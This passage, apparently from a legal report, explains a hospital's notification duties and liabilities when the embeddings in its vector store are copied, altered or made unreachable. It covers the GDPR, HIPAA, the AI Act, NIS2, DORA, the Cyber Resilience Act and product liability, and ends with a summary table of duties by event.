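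A company that hosts the hospital's vector store must tell the hospital about a breach without undue delay, and it does not have to assess the risk first. The hospital normally counts as aware once the host has told it. If a host discovers an intrusion at 9 a.m. on Monday and takes the full 48 hours that Qdrant's agreement allows, the hospital finds out at 9 a.m. on Wednesday and has until 9 a.m. on Saturday to notify the authority.

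This duty applies only to a host that processes personal data. After the SRB judgment, a host that holds only vectors and random identifiers may argue that it processes none. The hospital should therefore include in the contract a duty to report intrusions by a set deadline, whether or not the vectors are personal data for the host.

An organisation that fails to notify can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to breaches of Article 32, which requires security appropriate to the risk, including the ability to restore access to data in good time. The EDPB treats failure to notify and inadequate security as separate infringements, so a hospital that left its store without a password and then didn't report the theft could be fined for both.

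### The proposal to report fewer breaches

According to CMS's *The EU’s digital omnibus*, the European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal of November 2025 would extend the deadline for reporting a breach to the authority from 72 to 96 hours. It would also require a report only if the breach is likely to result in a high risk, the threshold that now applies to telling individuals. The Commission also proposed a single EU entry point for reports. Companies may currently have to report cybersecurity incidents under several laws, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the digital legislative framework*.

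Member states accepted much of this. A June draft of their position, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), kept the 96-hour deadline and the high-risk threshold but replaced the EU entry point with one in each country. The position they agreed in October also has the 96-hour deadline, according to Diario Sabemos' *Bruselas quiere simplificar el RGPD* (2026), and White confirms that it has the national entry points. None of this is law yet, so the 72-hour deadline and the lower threshold still apply in December 2026.

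The higher reporting threshold would matter more than the extra day. A shop that lost the vectors of mildly embarrassing product reviews might only have to record the breach, while a hospital that lost the vectors of patient notes would usually still have to report it. The June draft would also have the EDPB propose lists of circumstances that are and are not likely to create a high risk. If those lists covered embeddings, organisations would have much less room to dispute whether a breach must be reported.

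A common breach notification form may arrive sooner. The EDPB's *Template [2026] for personal data breach notification* (2026) is a draft that the board adopted for public consultation on 8 June.

### When an intruder copies the vectors

If the intruder copied whole records, including the text, the intruder now has readable medical notes. The hospital must notify the authority and will almost certainly have to tell the patients.

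If the intruder copied only the vectors, the hospital could argue that the risk is low because nobody can read them. This argument is weak for short notes, because Vec2Text recovered most of the patients' names from short hospital extracts. It is stronger if the passages were long, the hospital removed names before embedding, or the intruder does not know the encoder. These facts may justify concluding that the risk is not high, but they hardly show that a risk is unlikely, so the hospital should notify the authority even if it decides not to write to patients.

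A hospital's letter to patients must describe the breach, its likely consequences and what the hospital is doing about it, in plain language, and name a contact. Most patients won't know what embeddings are, so the hospital could write that someone copied numbers computed from their medical notes and may be able to work out parts of the notes from them. It should add that such reconstructions can contain false details, because a patient may later have to deny a diagnosis they never had.

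In the US, HIPAA starts from a presumption. If someone obtains, sees or uses patient data in a way the law does not permit, the hospital must treat this as a breach unless it can show a low probability that the data were compromised. It has to consider at least four factors:

- what the data contain and how easily someone could identify the patients
- who obtained or used the data
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed them
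- how far the hospital has reduced the risk, for example by getting reliable assurances that the data were destroyed

Research on inversion and linkage attacks is relevant to the first factor. A hospital that wants to rely on its vectors being unreadable would have to explain why those attacks would fail on its own data.

Deadlines in the US are longer than in the EU. A hospital must tell patients without unreasonable delay and at most 60 days after discovering the breach. If the breach affects 500 people or more, it must inform the US health department within the same period. It can report smaller breaches to the department once a year, within 60 days after the year ends. A host that works for the hospital must inform it within 60 days, so American hospitals also have reason to agree a shorter period by contract. State breach laws can add duties.

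HIPAA does not cover most health apps that people use on their own. Many of these come under the FTC's Health Breach Notification Rule, which also requires notice to users within 60 days.

### When encryption removes the duty to tell patients

Under the GDPR, an organisation does not have to tell individuals about a breach if it had made the data unintelligible to anyone not authorised to read it, for example by encryption. If the encryption is up to date, the key is safe and the organisation still has another copy of the data, it may not have to notify the supervisory authority either. HIPAA also requires notification only for "unsecured" data, which excludes data encrypted to a recognised standard.

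If a thief takes a hospital's encrypted backup disk without the key, the hospital has few duties. It must record the theft and reconsider its duties if the key later turns out to have leaked. But encryption at rest gives no exemption if the intruder logged in to a running database. The same applies under US guidance to an encrypted laptop that somebody has already unlocked.

Embedding a text is not encryption in this sense, because there is no secret key and anyone with the same encoder can attempt to invert the embedding. Modest noise and rounding do not qualify either, because attackers have recovered much of the text despite them. Distance-preserving encryption is a harder case because it has a key but still reveals which records resemble each other. A hospital that relied on it would have to persuade the authority that the data are unintelligible, and could not count on succeeding.

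Two other exceptions are narrower. An organisation need not tell individuals if it acted so quickly after the breach that the high risk is no longer likely to materialise. If contacting everyone would take disproportionate effort, it can make a public announcement instead.

### What patients can claim

Article 82 of the GDPR gives people a right to compensation for financial and other harm caused by an infringement. In 2019 hackers stole the data of more than six million people from Bulgaria's tax agency and published it. The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on the case in December 2023. It held that the break-in alone did not prove the agency's security was inadequate, but that the agency had to prove its security was appropriate and could not escape liability merely because criminals had caused the damage. The Court also held that a well-founded fear of future misuse can itself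 count as harm.

Fear does not always entitle a person to compensation. In a case from January 2024, a shop had handed a customer's papers to the wrong person and got them back within half an hour. The Court held that a purely hypothetical risk does not justify compensation when it is clear that the other person learned nothing from the data. A patient whose vectors were stolen would probably cite the inversion experiments to show that the fear is reasonable, and the hospital would probably cite the experiments' poor results with long texts. No reported judgment appears to have settled the question.

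Compensation can be small for each person but large in total. Germany's highest civil court suggested in November 2024 that about €100 might be appropriate for loss of control alone over data scraped from Facebook. If 10,000 patients each received €100, the hospital would owe €1 million. A patient who could prove that a blackmailer had used the data would have a much larger claim. HIPAA, by contrast, gives patients no right to sue for compensation, although state laws often do.

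### When an intruder alters the vectors

An intruder who swaps the vectors of Mrs Larsen's allergy and diet paragraphs causes an integrity breach, because the vectors are her personal data. The EDPB counts data as damaged if they have been altered or corrupted, or are no longer complete.

The danger is now physical, because a doctor may prescribe penicillin. The hospital should warn its doctors and switch the assistant off at once. It has 72 hours to notify the authority. Whether it must tell Mrs Larsen depends on whether a high risk to her is still likely. If it restores her vector within an hour and confirms from the assistant's log that nobody asked about her, it can reasonably argue that the risk has gone. If the vector was wrong for three weeks, the hospital has to find out which answers doctors received and which drugs patients got.

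The law is less clear about planted vectors. An intruder who fills the hospital's search results with copies of the visiting hours alters nobody's record, but can stop doctors from finding patients' data, which looks like a loss of availability. The intruder may also have had access to the records. The hospital should treat the attack as a breach unless it can rule out both the loss of availability and the access.

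An intruder who got into a hospital's system to alter data has usually had access to patient information too. HIPAA's presumption of a breach then applies, and the hospital would find it hard to show a low probability that the information was compromised. The hospital has a better argument if the attacker could only add documents and could not read the stored data.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

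Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to resist attempts by outsiders to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, the systems must have measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, which the Act describes as manipulation of the training data.

Altering stored embeddings is data poisoning under the Act if they are used to train a model. If a hospital trains a pneumonia classifier on embeddings of scans, for example, altering those embeddings is data poisoning even if nobody touches the scans. An assistant's language model is not trained on its vector store, so swapping vectors there falls instead under the Act's broader ban on leaving a system open to manipulation of its outputs.

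These duties apply mainly to the provider, meaning whoever develops the system, or has it developed, and then sells it or puts it into service under its own name. A hospital that builds its own assistant can be a provider, but one that buys an assistant is a deployer and has to monitor the system, keep logs and tell the provider about serious incidents.

The provider must report a serious incident to the national market surveillance authority once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between its system and the harm. The deadline is 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include death, serious harm to someone's health and violations of fundamental rights. A near miss, such as when a doctor spots the wrong advice in time, generally does not count.

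Whether any of this applies to the hospital's assistant depends on its purpose. If it only finds passages, it may not be high-risk. If its maker intends it to help doctors choose drugs, it is probably a medical device, and most such software is high-risk. For medical devices, the AI Act's reporting duty covers only violations of fundamental rights, because the maker must already report injuries under the EU's medical device rules.

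None of the AI Act's high-risk duties applies yet. EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported the Council's approval of an amendment in June. The amendment, in force since 27 July, postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need a safety assessment, including medical devices. The incident-reporting article is in a different chapter, but it has little effect until the rules that define high-risk systems apply.

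### Who pays for a wrong answer

If Mrs Larsen receives penicillin and has a severe reaction, she can sue the hospital for negligence under national law. A court would ask whether the doctor should have opened her record and whether the hospital should have noticed the tampering. She could also claim under Article 82 if poor data security caused the injury.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers software and AI systems, gives her a third option, a claim against the software's maker. The injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. An intruder's contribution to the harm does not reduce the maker's liability to her. A court could well find an assistant defective if it was sold with a store that accepted changes from anyone.

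A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and presumes a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely. This may help patients in cases involving altered vectors, since they cannot inspect the store or recompute an embedding.

Member states had to adopt laws implementing the directive by 9 December 2026, and those laws apply to products placed on the market or put into service after that date. An assistant the hospital bought in 2025 stays under the old rules unless someone substantially modifies it. Free open-source software outside commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds an exempt vector store into a commercial product can be liable for the store's defects.

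Corrupted data also count as damage, but only if the owner does not use them professionally. The hospital therefore cannot claim for the cost of re-embedding its notes. A family could claim if defective photo software corrupted its picture library, unless it could restore the pictures from a backup at no cost. The directive does not provide compensation for a privacy violation alone, so it does little for people whose vectors an intruder only copied.

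### When the store is unreachable for 36 hours

In an example from the EDPB's guidance that is close to this event, a cyberattack makes a hospital's medical records unavailable for 30 hours, and the hospital must notify both the authority and the patients. A backup does not always remove this duty. Wyrick's *5 key takeaways from the EDPB's final guidelines* describes a second set of EDPB guidance (2021) that covers 18 invented breaches. One is a ransomware attack on a hospital that can restore its data within days. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the board still considers the risk high because patients suffer from the lack of data in the meantime.

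If the assistant goes down but doctors can still open Mrs Larsen's file and read it page by page, the outage probably slows them down without endangering anyone, and the hospital only has to record it. The assessment changes if the vector store held the only copy of some notes, if the assistant kept answering without any retrieved passages, or if an overloaded emergency department had come to depend on the assistant.

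Whether a loss of access is a personal data breach also depends on its cause. A power failure or an attack that blocks access can be a breach, but planned maintenance is not, according to the EDPB. A supplier's announced withdrawal of an encoder looks more like a business decision than a breach of security, so the GDPR's notification duty probably does not apply. The hospital must still be able to restore access to its data.

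In the US, an outage without an intruder is not a breach under HIPAA, but the law still requires hospitals to have backups and plans for recovering data and working in an emergency. When ransomware encrypts patient data, however, the health department's 2016 guidance treats this as a breach because the attacker has taken control of the data. The hospital must then notify patients unless it can show a low probability of compromise or had already encrypted the data so that the attacker could not read them. Under the guidance, a high risk to the data's availability or integrity may indicate a compromise even if nothing was copied.

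### Outage reports from hospitals, hosts, banks and software makers

NIS2, the EU's directive on cybersecurity in important sectors, applies to most medium-sized and large hospitals through national laws. These hospitals must report any incident that causes, or could cause, severe disruption, serious financial loss or considerable harm to others. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of the incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month of that notification.

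Suppose the store fails at 8 a.m. on Monday and returns at 8 p.m. on Tuesday. If the failure is significant, the early warning is due by 8 a.m. on Tuesday, so the hospital has to judge how serious the outage is before service returns. The fuller notification is due by 8 a.m. on Thursday, as is any report under the GDPR. The hospital may also have to report a theft or alteration of vectors under NIS2, because the directive covers incidents of every kind.

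NIS2 also applies to cloud companies, under stricter thresholds that the Commission set in 2024. A cloud provider must generally report any unscheduled outage that makes its service completely unavailable for more than 30 minutes. The company that hosts the vectors may therefore have to report an outage that the hospital only needs to record.

DORA, the EU's regulation on digital resilience in finance, applies to banks and insurers. If a bank can't reach the payment embeddings it uses to detect fraud, it must classify the incident by criteria such as the length of the outage, the number of clients affected and the importance of the service. If the incident is major, the bank must send its supervisor a first report within four hours of classifying it and no later than 24 hours after noticing it. The bank must also tell its clients if the incident affects their financial interests.

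Since 11 September 2026, the Cyber Resilience Act has required companies that sell software and connected devices in the EU to report actively exploited flaws in their products and severe incidents that affect the products' security. They must give an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72, and must also inform affected users. HiddenLayer disclosed the Chroma flaw in May, before this duty began, but a commercial vector-store maker would now have to report such a flaw once it learned that attackers were exploiting it. Most of the Act's other requirements start in December 2027.

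A single incident can trigger several of these reports. If an attacker uses a flaw in a vector store to break into a bank's system and copy customer data, the store's maker reports the flaw, and the bank reports to both its financial supervisor and the data protection authority. According to Conventus Law, the Commission's proposal would let a report under the Cyber Resilience Act also satisfy NIS2 if it contains the required information. The Brussels Times reports that the member states' version also includes common rules for cross-border incidents.

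For ordinary downtime, the contract usually matters most. If a host promises that its service will work 99.9% of the time, it can be down for 43 minutes in a 30-day month. A 36-hour outage, 5% of the month, breaks that promise, but many contracts limit compensation to a credit against the bill. If the hospital pays €2,000 a month and the contract gives a 25% credit, it gets €500, which won't cover a night of extra staff. A hospital that needs faster recovery has to negotiate for it or pay for a second host.

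### When the logs cannot show what happened

The hospital may know that an intruder had a valid login for three days but have no log of what they read or wrote. Unauthorised access is a breach under the GDPR even if the hospital cannot prove that the intruder copied anything. Copying affects only the level of risk.

The EDPB's guidance takes a similar approach to a lost memory stick with unencrypted personal data. The owner often cannot tell whether anyone has read the data, but must notify because the owner has at least lost access to them. There is no penalty for reporting an incident that turns out to be harmless, and the EDPB advises organisations to notify if in doubt.

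HIPAA has the same result because it places the burden of proof on the hospital. If the hospital kept no logs, it can hardly show a low probability that the intruder acquired the data, so it must notify unless the other factors are very favourable.

The GDPR requires the hospital to tell patients if the breach is likely to put them at high risk, but a letter to 10,000 people about a theft that never happened would cause needless fear. The hospital can reasonably decide by asking what the intruder could have done with their access and how harmful that would be. If a criminal could read the vectors and text of psychiatric notes for three days, the hospital should write to the patients. If a researcher found an open store, reported it within the hour and confirmed in writing that they had deleted their sample, notifying the authority may be enough. An authority can overrule the hospital's decision,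 so the hospital should write down its reasons.

An organisation can check for possible alterations afterwards, but often not before the deadline for notifying the authority. Re-embedding a large store can take three and a half days, and the hospital has only 72 hours. It should notify the authority first, check the notes of its current inpatients within the first hours, and send the remaining results later. Until the check is complete, doctors should treat the assistant's answers as unverified or stop using it.

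The first notice should separate what the hospital knows from what it does not. "The intruder could read and change all records, and we cannot tell whether they did" is more useful to an authority than "We have no evidence of misuse", and safer for the hospital if a copy of the data appears online a month later.

### Enforcement and orders to delete models

No public enforcement action appears to have dealt with the theft, alteration or loss of embeddings in a vector store. This may be because such incidents are recent, or because regulators record them as ordinary database breaches. Any account of how an authority would assess the risk from copied text vectors is therefore a prediction.

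Regulators have acted against companies that should not have had face embeddings. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for building a database of billions of face photographs and converting the faces into biometric codes without people's consent. In the US, the FTC's order against Everalbum covered the company's models as well as its face embeddings.

The FTC has since ordered other companies to delete models. In 2022 it accused WW, formerly Weight Watchers, of collecting children's data through a diet app without their parents' permission. The settlement required WW to delete the data and any algorithms derived from them, and to pay $1.5 million. In 2023 the FTC alleged that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used a face recognition system that wrongly flagged customers as shoplifters. Rite Aid agreed to delete images of customers and the models and algorithms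 built from them, and to stop using face recognition for security for five years.

All these orders followed from the companies' own conduct. A hospital that lawfully trained a classifier on its patients' scans would not have to delete the classifier just because someone stole the embeddings. But an investigation after a theft may reveal that an organisation kept vectors it had promised to delete and trained a model on them, and it could then be ordered to delete the model too. The FTC's limited authority over non-profit organisations excludes many American hospitals from such orders.

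The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models says that European authorities may also order the deletion of a model developed with unlawfully processed data, if milder measures are not enough. None of the deletion orders discussed here concerned a model trained on vectors that an intruder had altered. The main legal reason to withdraw such a model is the operator's liability for the errors the model would make.

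### Duties by event

The table gives the main duties in December 2026, with later starting dates where they apply.

| Event | Who must tell whom | Test | Deadline | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors copied | host tells hospital | any personal data breach | without undue delay, or sooner by contract | damages, fines |
| | EU hospital tells data protection authority | unless a risk is unlikely | 72 hours | fines of up to €10 million or 2% of turnover |
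| | EU hospital tells patients | likely high risk, unless encryption protected the data | without undue delay | compensation under Article 82 |
| | US hospital tells patients and health department | unless a low probability of compromise can be shown | 60 days, or yearly to the department for small breaches | federal penalties, claims under state law |
| Vectors altered | the same parties as for copying | the same tests, with the risk of wrong treatment included | the same deadlines | as above, plus negligence |
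| | maker of a medical device tells device authority | serious incident under device rules | depends on severity | product liability, for products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |
| | provider of another high-risk AI system tells market surveillance authority | serious incident linked to the system | 15 days, or 10 after a death, in practice from December 2027 | fines under the AI Act |
| Store unreachable for 36 hours | EU hospital tells data protection authority and perhaps patients | danger from missing data | 72 hours; patients without undue delay | compensation if poor security caused harm |
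| | EU hospital or cloud host tells NIS2 authority | significant incident | 24 hours, 72 hours, then a final report | fines under national law |
| | bank tells financial supervisor | major incident under DORA | 4 hours after classification, 24 at most after noticing | supervisory penalties |
| | software maker tells cybersecurity authorities and users | exploited flaw or severe incident | 24 hours, then 72 | fines under the Cyber Resilience Act |
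| | US hospital tells patients and health department | ransomware, unless a low probability of compromise can be shown | 60 days, or yearly to the department for small breaches | federal penalties |
| | host compensates customer | downtime beyond the contract's limit | set by the contract | usually a credit against the bill |
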